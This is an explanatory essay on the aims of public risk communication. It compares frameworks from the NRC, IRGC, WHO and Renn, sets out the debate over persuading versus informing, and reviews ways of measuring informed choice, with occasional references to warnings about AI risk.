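# The aims of public risk communication: informing people, changing behaviour, earning trust and settling conflict

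## What risk communication is and the four aims assigned to it

Risk communication is the exchange of information about a danger between the people who study or manage it and the people it may harm. Examples include a leaflet on a medicine's side effects, a flood siren and a public meeting about a planned waste site. The field grew out of research on how people perceive risk, and at first it dealt mostly with chemicals, nuclear power and disease. More recently, companies, scientists and campaign groups have told the public that AI systems could do serious harm, including causing human extinction. They have to decide what these warnings are meant to achieve, which people who warn about pesticides and epidemics have argued over for decades.

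In *Concepts and guidelines for risk communication*, Renn adopts a 1986 definition by Vincent Covello, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Paul Slovic, who describe risk communication as "any purposeful exchange of information about health or environmental risks between interested ...". The information can concern how large the risk is, what it means, or what somebody has decided to do about it. The interested parties can be agencies, companies, unions, the media, scientists, pressure groups or individual citizens.

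Renn, a German sociologist, defends the word "purposeful". He argues that a message differs from noise because its sender wants to achieve something by sending it, even if the sender hides the purpose or the receiver misreads it. On this view, a full description of any risk communication has to include what the sender wants. He also defends the restriction to health and the environment, partly because a wider scope would make risk analysis hard to tell apart from other kinds of impact study. The World Health Organization (WHO) now uses a broader definition that includes threats to people's "economic or social wellbeing". A warning that AI will destroy livelihoods would count as risk communication under WHO's definition but not under the 1986 one.

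### Risk, hazard, perception and trust

The OECD (2002), an organisation of industrialised countries, separates hazard from risk in its guidance on communicating about chemicals. A hazard is a dangerous property that a substance has wherever it is. Risk also depends on who comes into contact with the substance and how they use it. Drain cleaner is as corrosive on a high shelf as on the kitchen floor, but a toddler is in far more danger from the bottle on the floor. The OECD notes that consumers find the distinction difficult.

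Experts usually express a risk as a number, such as deaths per year, which often differs from lay people's judgement of how dangerous something is. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, Fischhoff (1995) recalls an early finding that experts and lay people might agree on how many people a technology kills in an average year and still disagree about its "risk", possibly because lay people give more weight to the chance of a catastrophe. This suggests that public ignorance doesn't explain the whole difference. Fischhoff treats the potential size of a catastrophe as a scientific question, and how much it should count as a question of public policy.

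The expert's number also depends on choices. Shepherd and Frewer (1997), in *Risk communication*, repeat an example from American coal mining, where accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell over time while deaths per thousand employees rose. Anyone could use the same records to show that mining was getting safer or more dangerous.

Few people can check a toxicologist's estimate for themselves, so they have to decide whether to rely on the toxicologist. Trust is the willingness to rely on a person or institution that one cannot fully check. Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and reliability that would justify relying on them. People may distrust a careful agency or trust a negligent company. Research on persuasion mostly deals with how a source looks to its audience. Shepherd and Frewer report that a source's expertise seems to have little effect unless the source also seems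 trustworthy, and that expertise may even backfire by making the source seem remote from ordinary people. A speaker is most persuasive when the audience sees him arguing against his own interest, as when a company reports a fault in its own product. Such findings help a communicator win trust whether or not he deserves it.

### The four aims

The International Risk Governance Council, or IRGC, a body that advises on risk policy, published a white paper on risk governance in 2005. It gives risk communication four functions and credits them to Morgan and colleagues (1992) and to the OECD's guidance. In plain terms they are:

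1. Enlightenment: people understand a risk, and what the authorities are doing about it, well enough to judge for themselves. A medicine leaflet that gives the odds of each side effect has this aim.
2. Behaviour change: people act in a way the communicator has chosen. A fire service reminds households to test their smoke alarms.
3. Trust: people have confidence in the institutions that assess and manage the risk. A water company publishes its laboratory results after a contamination scare.
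4. Conflict resolution: parties who disagree about a risk take part in the decision and reach one they accept, or at least accept as fairly made. A council sits down with residents and the operator before it picks a site for an incinerator.

Success means something different for each aim. The leaflet succeeds if a patient reads and understands it, even if they then turn the medicine down. The smoke-alarm campaign fails if every household understands the message but nobody presses the button. The water company could raise confidence with honest results or doctored ones, and IRGC's wording of the third aim, confidence in institutions, does not by itself rule out the doctored ones.

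The format of a communication is a poor guide to its aim. Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* argues that risk communication requires dialogue, because nobody can know what information people need without talking to them. The aim of that dialogue is to inform people, and it may do nothing to resolve a dispute.

The introduction to the OECD guidance that IRGC credits lists four benefits of good communication: safe use of products, public confidence in "appropriate" decisions, a better understanding of which risks are acceptable, and information that lets consumers choose by their own standards. Conflict resolution is not among the four, though the guidance deals with it elsewhere. Unlike IRGC's list, the guidance also ranks the aims. Its "ultimate goal" is for people to reach a balanced judgement that reflects both the evidence and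 their own interests and values. Communicators should not set out to convince people that they have done the right thing, though other writers dispute this restriction.

### Three other lists

Covello, von Winterfeldt and Slovic sorted communication programmes into four types in 1986. Renn collected nine functions from the literature, and WHO currently uses its own wording. The table compares all three with IRGC's four aims.

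| Aim | Covello and colleagues, 1986 | Renn | IRGC, 2005 | WHO, current page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlightenment | Information and education | Enlightenment; right to know | Education and enlightenment | Informed decisions |
| Behaviour change | Behaviour change and protective action; disaster warnings and emergency information | Behavioural change; risk reduction; emergency preparedness | Training and behaviour change | Protective and preventive measures |
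| Trust | No entry | Legitimation | Confidence in institutions | Not part of the stated purpose |
| Conflict resolution | Joint problem-solving and conflict resolution | Public involvement; participation | Involvement in decisions and conflict resolution | Partly under "community engagement" |
| No clear counterpart | None | Attitude change | None | None |

The 1986 list has emergency warning where IRGC's has trust. *Risk Communication Objectives as a Measure of Effectiveness*, a page from the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), gives an example of each type. Its example of a warning is a siren that sounds when a chemical plant releases toxic gas. A siren is meant to change behaviour within minutes, so a later list could include warnings under the second aim, changing behaviour, with little loss. The OECD treats a crisis as a type of situation, in which the first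 goal is to reduce the damage and the second is to assure people that the organisation can cope. ATSDR's example of joint problem-solving is a public meeting "to inform citizens about a possible hazardous waste site". The same meeting would serve equally well as an example of information and education, which shows how easily an agency can label a meeting joint problem-solving when its only aim is to inform people.

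Renn's nine functions include several that the shorter lists leave out or blur. One is the right to know, which differs from enlightenment because an organisation can satisfy it by disclosing the facts, even if nobody understands them. In the United States, the Superfund Amendments and Reauthorization Act of 1986 gave communities a right to information about stocks and emissions of hazardous substances. Such disclosure can leave people no wiser, and Fischhoff warns that telling people much more than they need to know can be, and can appear, deliberately unhelpful.

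In Renn's table, legitimation means explaining and justifying how an institution manages a risk, to make the institution more credible. This is the trust aim from the institution's point of view. Attitude change is harder to classify. Renn defines it as winning acceptance for a decision or a source of risk, or as challenging the decision and increasing opposition to it. The second part of that definition covers communicators who want the public to trust the authorities less. An environmental group that campaigns against a reactor therefore fits Renn's table but doesn't obviously fit IRGC's. Renn's public involvement function is also unusual, because its purpose is to teach decision makers what the public is worried about.

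WHO's definition is the narrowest. Its current page gives one purpose, to enable people at risk to make informed decisions that reduce the effects of a threat and to take protective measures. This combines informing people with changing their behaviour, as though an informed person would always choose protection. The definition does not easily fit someone who understands a vaccine perfectly well and declines it. It also includes fewer parties than the 1986 definition, with experts or officials on one side and people who face the threat on the other. A union arguing with a company about solvents would count as risk communication under the 1986 definition but hardly does under WHO's.

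WHO gives trust different roles in different documents. *Emergencies* (2020), a set of questions and answers, treats it as a condition: without trust, people are unlikely to follow advice. *Communicating uncertainty in health emergencies* (2025) makes it the "overriding goal" of communication in an outbreak. MEDBOX's *Risk communications* lists informed decisions, "positive behaviour change" and the maintenance of trust side by side. An official who regards trust as a means can sacrifice some of it to get people vaccinated, while one who regards it as the overriding goal has a reason to hold back. None of the three documents includes conflict resolution. WHO defines community engagement separately, and its competency framework for emergency staff (WHO, 2024) describes the goal of that engagement as empowering communities and developing shared leadership. This covers cooperation on solutions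 that people find acceptable and workable, but not what to do when the parties want incompatible things.

The lists overlap heavily, but they were not drawn up independently. Renn, Hans Kastenholz and William Leiss wrote the first draft of the OECD guidance that IRGC credits.

### From educating to persuading to exchange

Leiss (1996), in *Three Phases in the Evolution of Risk Communication Practice*, divides the preceding twenty years by what practitioners emphasised. In the first phase they emphasised the risk itself and the need to manage it in exacting detail, and the public was expected to learn the experts' numbers. In the second they treated statements about risk as acts of persuasion, meant to win listeners over to a point of view. In the third, companies and public bodies began to accept responsibility for getting both the science and the communication right. The turn to two-way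 exchange belongs roughly to this third phase. Shepherd and Frewer describe joint problem-solving as a departure from the older picture in which experts supply information and the public receives it. Fischhoff describes a similar development in eight steps. Most begin with the hope that "All we have to do is" complete some task, such as getting the numbers right, telling people the numbers, explaining them or, later, making people partners. His last step is "All of the above", because each stage builds on the earlier ones without replacing them. A resident on a siting committee, for example, still needs someone to explain the odds of a leak. Every year, Fischhoff observes, some new industry or institution discovers that it has a risk problem, and it can easily start from the first step.

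### Private and civic action

"Behaviour change" can mean asking people to protect themselves or, quite differently, asking them to act as citizens, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Shepherd and Frewer report that the US National Research Council drew a related distinction in 1989, between communication about personal action and communication in public debate. They also cite Sharlin's case study of how the US Environmental Protection Agency handled ethylene dibromide, a pesticide. Sharlin argued that the agency has to regulate on the basis of statistics for the whole population, but that it informs the public effectively only if it tells individuals what the risk means for them.

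Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, illustrates both kinds of action. Renn recounts that in 1981 Joel Nobel, a Philadelphia physician, measured a concentration in his home nearly 14 times the level often regarded as safe. A householder with such a reading can ventilate the cellar without anyone's permission. Nobel also wanted institutions to take notice, but he had almost no success, despite his good contacts in the national press. The national press covered radon at length only after a more dramatic case in 1985 alarmed the state of Pennsylvania into starting a survey programme.

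Renn counts changes in individual behaviour and changes in the response of social groups as equally legitimate objectives, but the two put a communicator in different positions. Advice to test for radon has few opponents. Someone who promotes a petition is seeking a rule or programme that will bind other people or cost them money. Some of those people disagree, so the communicator has taken a side in the kind of dispute that the fourth aim is supposed to settle. Most warnings about existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, lead to requests for civic action such as signing a petition, because households have no equivalent of a radon test to buy.

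Suppose a regulator writes one letter to the households around a chemical plant. In it, the regulator gives the odds of a leak, tells people to shut their windows when the siren sounds, vouches for the inspectors and invites everyone to a hearing on the plant's expansion. Stating the odds frankly might make the inspectors seem less reassuring. Praising the inspectors might persuade opponents of the expansion that the regulator has already decided. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, a review for the 40th anniversary of the Society for Risk Analysis, concludes that exploring the several forms of risk communication is more productive than settling on one generic version, which would suggest sending more than one letter. But the households would read all the letters and know that they came from the same regulator, so the messages could still conflict. Can one communication serve all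 four aims, or does succeeding at one have to mean doing worse at another?

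## Arguments over whether a communicator may persuade as well as inform

The sharpest disagreement is over combining the first two aims, informing people and changing their behaviour. A health department may want parents both to understand a vaccine and to accept it. If it cares more about acceptance, it may leave out of its leaflet anything that could put parents off. The US National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), written by a committee on risk perception, examines this problem in detail.

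### Informing, influencing and deceiving

For the committee, informing someone means helping them understand the facts that bear on a choice well enough to choose in line with their own values. They don't need every known fact, and a more precise figure is worth giving only if it would help them choose better. Influencing someone means moving their beliefs or actions in a direction the sender has chosen. An anti-drug campaign that relies on famous athletes succeeds if it keeps some teenagers from addiction, even if they learn nothing about what heroin does. But a person who knows all the risks may still smoke, skydive or leave a seat belt unbuckled. The number of people who changed their behaviour therefore can't show how many made an informed choice.

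The committee then arranges techniques along a line from pure information to deception. Highlighting is close to the information end. No readable message can hold every detail, so the writer has to choose, for example, whether to report illnesses as well as deaths. Framing means choosing between descriptions of the same facts. In one study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a hypothetical vaccine cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it less when told that it worked in half of cases than when told that it worked fully against one of two equally common strains. Further along, a writer can pick only helpful facts, attack a weak version of the opposing case, or number the arguments to make them look stronger. Appeals to authority and emotion can depend even less on the facts. A film of a patient in the last stage of emphysema adds no information to the statement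 that smoking causes emphysema, but it changes the effect on the viewer. Deception includes lying, withholding information, and making true statements without a vital qualification.

This order is only rough, because several techniques can both inform and persuade. An appeal to authority, for example, can fairly summarise expert opinion or leave out every scientist who disagrees. Readers therefore often can't tell whether a message is meant to inform or to influence them. Some senders exploit this by persuading people while appearing to inform them. This works best when nobody notices, and being found out can badly damage the sender's credibility.

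Finally, the committee distinguishes a message that succeeds for its sender from risk communication that succeeds as a whole. The National Research Council's *Problems of Risk Communication*, a later chapter of the same book, gives an example from the early AIDS epidemic. Until 1982, American blood banks rejected evidence that transfusions could transmit AIDS and told the public that the blood supply was "safe". They knew only that nobody had convincingly demonstrated the risk. They wanted to reassure donors, and a message that did so would have met their goal but left everyone less well informed.

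The National Research Council's committee counts risk communication as a whole successful if it raises people's understanding and leaves them satisfied that they are adequately informed, within the limits of available knowledge. It adds the second condition because people reject accurate information from sources they distrust. A comforting falsehood could also leave people satisfied, so the second condition is useful only alongside the first. The committee also concludes that making each communicator more effective could lower the quality of the whole debate, which is awkward for anyone who trains communicators.

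People can still learn from slanted messages. Judges and elected officials often learn by comparing the claims of rivals who they know are trying to influence them. But this depends on the rivals having the means to answer each other, and government and industry can pay for far more research than environmental groups or trade unions can.

### When a public agency may try to influence people

The committee agreed that it is always appropriate to inform people and never appropriate to deceive them. After considerable debate, it found no rule for the techniques in between, but it described what seems to make influence acceptable.

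Whether an agency may persuade depends largely on what it wants people to do. The committee expected less controversy over urging parents to vaccinate children against diphtheria than against swine influenza, and less over seat belts than over motorcycle helmets. People accept influence more readily when the danger is well established or threatens children, or when the behaviour harms others, as drunk driving does. Techniques that come closer to deception need a clearer and more important public purpose.

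The committee's main condition is that a government may try to influence citizens only if "some legitimate public process" has decided that doing so serves an important public purpose. Congress, for instance, debated and approved the warnings on cigarette packets. Weaker authority is sometimes enough. The Environmental Protection Agency had only its general mandate when it urged people to test their homes for radon, and the public widely welcomed the campaign. But in 1976, while Californians were preparing to vote on the future of nuclear power, a federal energy office in San Francisco distributed 78,000 pamphlets defending the industry's safety. Congress was outraged, and the agency lost credibility. The committee still did not rule out all advocacy by officials before a political decision, because officials may be best placed to warn of a danger. Some, for example, had pressed the government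 to support a treaty on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

These conditions partly describe what the public tolerates, which isn't the same as what is right. The committee notes that public support for persuasive messages about AIDS was minimal while the disease seemed to threaten only gay men, Haitians and people who injected drugs. Support rose quickly once children, haemophiliacs and heterosexual adults seemed to be at risk, although the first groups had needed protection just as much. The committee concedes that officials often discover the limits of acceptable advocacy only by overstepping them. It advises officials to seek political approval before any unusually strong campaign and to have independent reviewers look for bias. It sets a stricter standard for officials than for companies or pressure groups because officials hold a public trust.

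### The case for informing only, and the replies

Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020) take a stricter line in *Five rules for evidence communication*. Their group at Cambridge, which includes the statistician David Spiegelhalter, wants to help people understand what is known without leading them to a particular decision. Its first rule is to inform, not persuade. Plus' *Be clear be trustworthy* lists the other four as giving balance without false balance, disclosing uncertainties, stating the quality of the evidence and preparing people for misinformation. Blastland and colleagues accept that engaging stories and persuasive language often work, but consider them dangerous. Fischhoff made a similar case in 2007 for "nonpersuasive communication" about climate change, a subject on which many scientists feel a strong urge to persuade.

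One argument against persuasion is about respect, since someone who persuades has already decided what the audience should do and may not know what its members value. *The Constitution of Risk Communication in Advanced Liberal Societies* (Wardman, 2008) recounts a political version of this worry, which Fischhoff raised in 1990. He argued that policymakers tend to call in psychologists when the public's behaviour threatens their policies. If the psychologists claim to know why people object, officials may see less need to let the objectors speak for themselves. Another argument is about consequences. Egger, in *No attempts at persuasion, just plain honest information*, warns that researchers lose trust when they seem to have a mission of their own. That warning depends on how audiences react and could prove wrong, whereas respect would be a reason for restraint even if persuasion worked and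 nobody minded it.

Supporters of persuasion reply that many risks fall on third parties. A driver's freedom to risk his own life doesn't entitle him to risk other people's, so informing him and respecting his choice isn't enough. Someone who favours only informing could answer that such cases call for laws. But a campaign restricts people less than a ban does, and a legislature that may prohibit drunk driving may presumably also pay for advertisements against it. This argument justifies trying to influence behaviour that endangers others, but it gives little support to campaigns about risks that people impose only on themselves.

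Another argument for persuasion is that in an emergency officials sometimes have to act immediately or not at all, so they must warn people before the data are in. Even without an emergency, a motorist entering the mountains needs a sign that says "Hills and Curves Next 10 Miles", and a formal risk analysis would get in the way. These are good reasons to be brief and give instructions, but they don't justify claiming certainty, since officials can say "we don't know yet, but leave now" as quickly as they can give a false assurance.

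The broadest reply is that nobody can inform without influencing. Wardman cites Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argue that authorities inevitably steer people's choices, and should therefore steer people towards their own welfare while leaving them free to choose otherwise. They call this position libertarian paternalism. Research on framing supports part of this argument. Even showing people two descriptions of the same choice doesn't reliably reveal what they "really" prefer, because they often reverse their preference after reading the second.

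Communicators have to select facts, but some selections are more partisan than others. The writer of a vaccine leaflet can include the facts most likely to matter to a parent's decision, or only those most likely to persuade the parent to vaccinate. Reviewers with different interests can often detect the difference. For its own reports, the National Research Council relies on balanced committees and independent review rather than rules about wording. No leaflet will be purely informative, but that isn't a reason for communicators to stop trying to make it so.

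### O'Neill on trust and trustworthiness

Both sides worry about losing public trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill wants people to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the untrustworthy. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she denies that more trust is a sensible aim, pointing out that the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. In *How to trust intelligently* (2013), she argues that trust is well placed when it is limited to the matters in which the other party is trustworthy, so one might sensibly trust a doctor about a rash but not about a pension.

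If she is right, an institution should first make itself trustworthy and then give people evidence to judge it by. It can't produce trust directly because, as Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* says, the other party gives or withholds it. Good auditing can support trust, but only because it also reveals untrustworthiness.

This changes what counts as success for the third aim. If a water company publishes a series of failed tests and its customers trust it less, the company has failed by IRGC's wording of the aim as confidence in institutions. It may still have done what it should on O'Neill's view, and so may a campaign group that exposes a negligent regulator.

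O'Neill doesn't think that publishing everything makes an institution trustworthy. She compares constant demands for openness to pulling up plants to see how their roots are growing. She also warns that full disclosure can overload people and leave them less certain. Spiegelhalter draws on her idea of "intelligent transparency", which requires more than releasing a large number of documents.

### John on openness that misleads

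John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, goes much further and argues that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, reconstructs his argument before criticising it. In this argument, a lay person who accepts a scientific claim relies on two judgments, first that she should accept whatever meets scientists' standards, and second that scientific institutions work well enough that the claims scientists announce have met those standards. John thinks climate sceptics typically accept the first and doubt the second.

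Many people compare institutions with an idealised picture of science. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* gives as examples the beliefs that science delivers certainty and that scientists who revise a result must have done bad work. To people who hold such beliefs, normal scientific practice can look like misconduct. In 2009 somebody released emails between climate scientists, including one about using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Closer inspection found nothing like fraud, but the emails gave some readers a reason to reject well-founded claims. Interested parties can exploit such misunderstandings.

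John therefore allows scientists to practise "well-leading", his term for the benevolent counterpart of misleading. They may mask uncertainties or pretend to more precision than they have, if this brings the audience to the soundest beliefs. He forbids only "wishful speaking", a term modelled on wishful thinking. Moore thinks the practice is common. He quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says his colleagues openly disagree about trade agreements in seminars but hide their doubts in public to avoid giving ammunition to "the barbarians". Much of this is deception by the National Research Council's definition.

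Moore's main objection is that well-leading fails if the speaker admits to it. Well-leading also needs an audience that already trusts the speaker, but the people in John's own example start out suspicious. *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (Impact Ethics, 2026) predicts, contrary to John, that trust erodes when people suspect officials of keeping information from them for their own good.

Moore also doubts that each citizen has to judge the scientists alone. People rely on intermediaries, such as a parliamentary inquiry, a newspaper or a patients' group, that have studied the matter more closely. AIDS activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and may have improved the science. Intermediaries can be wrong too, so relying on them partly replaces the problem of judging experts with the problem of judging intermediaries. But their existence weakens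 John's case for concealment, because an informed intermediary can explain why an alarming email is innocent.

Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position, and Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, defends honesty and transparency with arguments from science journalism. *Lying increases trust in science* accepts much of John's diagnosis and holds that openness about good news raises trust while openness about bad news lowers it. Its preferred remedy is to teach people that science is fallible, which would remove the misunderstanding on which John's argument depends but take far longer than masking an uncertainty. Experiments can test whether openness lowers trust, but I see no experiment that could settle whether such a loss would justify misleading people.

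### Why involve the public at all

Wardman adapts three kinds of reason for communicating with people, and for giving them a part in decisions, from the political scientist Daniel Fiorino. The normative reason is that it is right, because people are the best judges of their own interests and should have a say over risks that affect them. The instrumental reason is that it helps somebody get what they want, such as a permit or a ban. The substantive reason is that it improves the decision, because residents and workers know things that experts have missed.

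A case in the National Research Council's book fits all three. In 1985 the company ECOFLO won approval for a hazardous waste plant in Greensboro, North Carolina, where another firm had recently failed. Its manager asked the fire department and neighbours what they wanted, and changed his plans in response. Environmentalists hosted a public meeting with him, and the final hearing lasted 15 minutes. Residents had a say, the company got its permit, and the plans took account of local advice. But the plant was easier to accept than most, because it would reduce the amount of toxic material in the area and would take no dioxins or radioactive waste. The case therefore can't show how much the consultation achieved.

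The reasons for consulting the public matter most when they support different actions. A company that consults only for instrumental reasons can stop listening once it has the votes. An agency that consults after making its decision can do little except persuade people to accept it, and people may notice. The National Research Council doesn't insist that participants get the final say, but it wants organisers to tell them at the start how limited their influence will be.

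Wardman also describes four idealised models of how communication works:

- In the risk message model, a sender puts information into a message and a receiver takes it out. If the receiver disagrees, the sender tends to blame noise or ignorance.
- In the risk dialogue model, participants work out together, as equals, what a risk means. This can cost a lot, attract mainly people with strong views, and still fail when their principles differ deeply.
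- In the risk field model, organisations compete to have their view accepted, using unequal amounts of money, knowledge, connections and prestige.
- In the risk government model, talk about risk teaches people to monitor and control themselves. A nutrition label gives shoppers information, but it also makes their health their own responsibility.

Wardman's last model complicates the idea of only informing people. The National Research Council uses nutrition labels as an example of a message that informs choice. Wardman doesn't dispute that they inform, but in this model it also matters who has to act on the information. By relying on labels, a government can respect every shopper's choice and still shift onto shoppers a burden that it might have placed on food companies.

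### Which conflicts between the aims are logical

Some conflicts between the four aims follow from what the aims mean, so better leaflets would not remove them. Others depend on predictions about how people will react, which evidence can confirm or refute.

The aims of informing people and changing their behaviour conflict logically in one respect. A communicator who leaves people free to choose can't also guarantee what they will choose, because a well-informed person may choose the risk. Both aims can still succeed if most people who understand the danger decide to avoid it. How often that happens is an empirical question, and it probably differs between seat belts and a medical test with serious drawbacks.

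Whether enlightenment and trust conflict as aims depends on which kind of trust the communicator wants. If an agency is negligent, accurate information gives people a good reason to distrust it, so nobody can consistently promise both full understanding and undiminished confidence. Full understanding is consistent with well-placed trust. John's claim that openness causes unwarranted distrust is a prediction about the effects of openness, so it doesn't show that these two aims contradict each other.

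Understanding and conflict resolution are compatible, but neither guarantees the other. People who fully understand a proposal may still want different things, and a resident may object more strongly after learning that she will bear the burdens while others get the benefits. Wardman adds that poor communication can create needless disputes. It therefore takes testing to find out whether information will calm or intensify a particular dispute.

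A campaign to change behaviour can damage trust if people feel manipulated, or earn it if the advice proves sound. Both are predictions about how people will react, whereas deception logically conflicts with trustworthiness because honesty is part of being trustworthy. The public may trust a deceptive campaign for years, but only because nobody has found out that the trust is misplaced.

Asking people to wear seat belts rarely prevents anyone from settling a dispute, but a communicator who asks them to support a law takes a side in one. An advocate can still argue for a result and accept a fair decision against it, as a candidate can accept losing an election. Advocates contradict themselves only if they promise to leave the decision to the parties but refuse to accept any outcome except the one they want. Whether opponents will believe an advocate who offers to host the negotiations is an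 empirical question.

Trust and conflict resolution are logically compatible, and each may help the other. Wardman suggests that people won't hand over control of a decision to an opponent they distrust, but settling a dispute may not require them to. Moore argues that distrust leads people to demand scrutiny and safeguards, which make honest conduct more likely. Residents who distrust a plant's operator might accept the plant if they can appoint their own inspector, which would end the dispute without increasing their trust in the operator.

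## How success is measured for each aim

To test either side's predictions about how people react, researchers need a measure of success for each aim. ATSDR's *Evaluation Primer on Health Risk Communication Programs* advises planners to begin by stating their objectives and how they will evaluate them. But each aim can be measured in several competing ways, and the same leaflet can do well on one measure and badly on another.

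### Tests of knowledge

The obvious way to find out whether a leaflet informed people is to ask them questions afterwards. A recall question asks for a fact from the page, such as how many women in 1,000 get a false alarm from a mammogram. A comprehension question asks what the fact means, such as whether a woman with a positive result definitely has cancer. *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* describes a trial in which researchers asked seven multiple-choice questions, six about concepts and one about a number. A woman could therefore get six right without knowing any figures.

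The result depends on when researchers test people. Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, examined 16 systematic reviews and found that the tests took place anywhere from moments after people gave consent to more than a year later. An early test mostly shows what people can remember for a few minutes, while a late one also reflects what they have since forgotten or learned elsewhere.

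Quiz scores also depend on what the quiz writer thinks people should know. In a surgical trial that Sprosen and colleagues cite, 88% of patients wanted to know how the operation would affect their activities in the short term, but 62% wanted the technical details. Patients who had learned what they wanted to know could still score badly on a quiz about technical details. In another study, women disagreed about whether they would want to hear about overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Whoever writes a quiz on breast screening has to decide whether women need to know about it.

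Other measures record how well informed people feel. The Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, for patients who join clinical trials, has 20 items on what patients understand and a separate 14 on how well they think they understand it. The Decisional Conflict Scale, which the 16 reviews discussed more often than any other measure, records how unsure people are about a decision, so a confident patient who has misunderstood everything could get an excellent score. Anxiety is an even worse guide to how well informed people are, because those who have just understood that they are in danger have good reason to be anxious. Even so, 30% of the studies in a 2017 review of decision aids (tools that help patients choose) measured it.

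### Comparing lay and expert mental models

A quiz shows which facts people get wrong, but often not why. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2012) start from the rule that a communication should concentrate on what people need to know but don't already. To follow it, researchers have to find out both what matters and what people believe.

The researchers begin by drawing the experts' knowledge as an influence diagram, in which arrows run from each factor to the things it affects. In a diagram for radon, one arrow might run from cracks in the cellar floor to the amount of gas in the house, and another from the gas to lung cancer. Then they use open-ended interviews to learn how members of the audience think the danger works. *Mental Models Interviews* (2012), by the same team, calls this the critical first step in learning what people already know. Next, they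 give a structured questionnaire to more people to find out how common each belief is. They write the message only after these steps, and then test it too.

The interviews come before the questionnaire because researchers can't write questions about mistakes that haven't occurred to them. According to Issues in Science and Technology, people overestimate how well they understand one another, and the error grows as their backgrounds differ more. Suppose a householder knows that radon comes from the ground and causes lung cancer, but believes that it contaminates a house permanently. She would pass a quiz on those facts and still see no point in testing her home. An engineer might never think to ask about permanent contamination, but an interviewer who let the householder talk would probably hear her mention it.

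Interviews take time, so some researchers use written questionnaires instead. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* describes a study that did this because the professionals had little time. The first questionnaire had open-ended questions and the second had multiple-choice ones. The drawback of written questionnaires is that researchers cannot follow up a puzzling answer on the spot.

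A bigger limitation is that the method treats the experts' diagram as correct. A farmer who mentions something that isn't in the diagram may be mistaken, or may know something the experts missed. *New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults* describes a version of the method that partly allows for this, in which researchers test both whether people understand a message and whether it helps them get the results they themselves prefer.

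### The measure of informed choice

*A measure of informed choice* (Marteau, Dormandy and Michie, 2001) defines an informed choice as one in which a person has the relevant knowledge, decides in line with their own values and acts on the decision. Its measure combines an eight-item knowledge scale, a four-item attitude scale and a record of whether the person had the medical test they were offered. The attitude scale stands in for values, although liking a test is a limited indication of a person's values.

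To measure whether a person's choice about a test is informed, researchers record yes or no for whether the person has good knowledge, likes the test and has it. The choice counts as informed if the person has good knowledge and either likes the test and has it, or dislikes it and doesn't have it.

| Knowledge | Attitude to the test | Has the test | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Favourable | Yes | Informed |
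| Good | Unfavourable | No | Informed |
| Good | Favourable | No | Not informed |
| Good | Unfavourable | Yes | Not informed |
| Poor | Either | Either | Not informed |

An informed refusal counts for as much as an informed acceptance, so a clinic can't raise its score by pushing reluctant people to attend. The third row is more problematic, because a woman who knows the facts and wants the test but can't get a day off work is recorded as "not informed", even though no leaflet could have helped her.

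The result also depends on the cutoffs researchers choose for attitude and knowledge. *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography screening*, a trial plan, uses an attitude scale from 6 to 30 and treats every score below 24 as negative. A woman who scores 23 has given screening an average of almost four out of five. Even if she knows the facts and intends to be screened, her choice counts as uninformed because her "negative" attitude doesn't match her intention. The pass mark for knowledge is 8 out of 13 in the same plan and 4 out of 6 in *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study of pregnant women.

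*Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching*, a plan for a trial with multiple sclerosis patients, sets the pass mark for "adequate" knowledge at the score that the best 30% of patients reach before the trial begins. Around 70% therefore start without "adequate" knowledge, however much they know. Researchers can still use this mark to see whether one group improves more than another, but the percentage of informed patients means little by itself.

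*Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening*, a Danish trial, reported knowledge, attitudes and attendance separately. This avoided arbitrary cut-offs, but the trial could not show how many people had made an informed choice. The Dutch scan study kept the combined measure and added deliberation, meaning whether a woman had thought the decision over. Without it, a woman who knew the facts and liked the test could count as having made an informed choice even if she went only because the appointment came in the post.

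Many studies don't check whether patients' choices fit their values. In one review that Sprosen and colleagues examined, 60 of 86 trials of decision aids measured knowledge, and only 13 measured whether the choice matched the patient's values. Knowledge questions have right answers, which probably makes them easier to write and mark. But a researcher who measures only knowledge can't tell whether patients used it. Sprosen and colleagues found no agreed way of defining or measuring informed choice, and they judged 10 of the 16 reviews they examined to be at high risk of bias.

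### Intention, self-report and observed action

Researchers can measure whether a message changed behaviour by asking people what they intend to do, asking them later what they did, or observing what they do. Studies of informed choice include examples of all three. *Informed Choice in the German Mammography Screening Program* is based on stated intentions. The multiple sclerosis researchers planned to ask patients about their treatment after six months. The Danish researchers used a national database to check whether each person had returned a stool sample within 90 days of the first invitation.

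These differences make studies hard to compare. In one review that Sprosen and colleagues summarise, researchers measured choices by people's preferences or intentions in 72% of cases, and by the test or treatment people actually had in 17%. In another review, the figures were 19% and 80%.

A message usually has a smaller effect on action than on intention, partly for an arithmetical reason. Imagine a leaflet that raises the share of householders who intend to test for radon from 30% to 50%. Suppose that 40% of those who intend to test go on to do so, along with 5% of those who don't intend to. Without the leaflet, 15.5% of all householders test their homes, and with it 22.5% do. A 20-point effect on intention has become a 7-point effect on action. In general:

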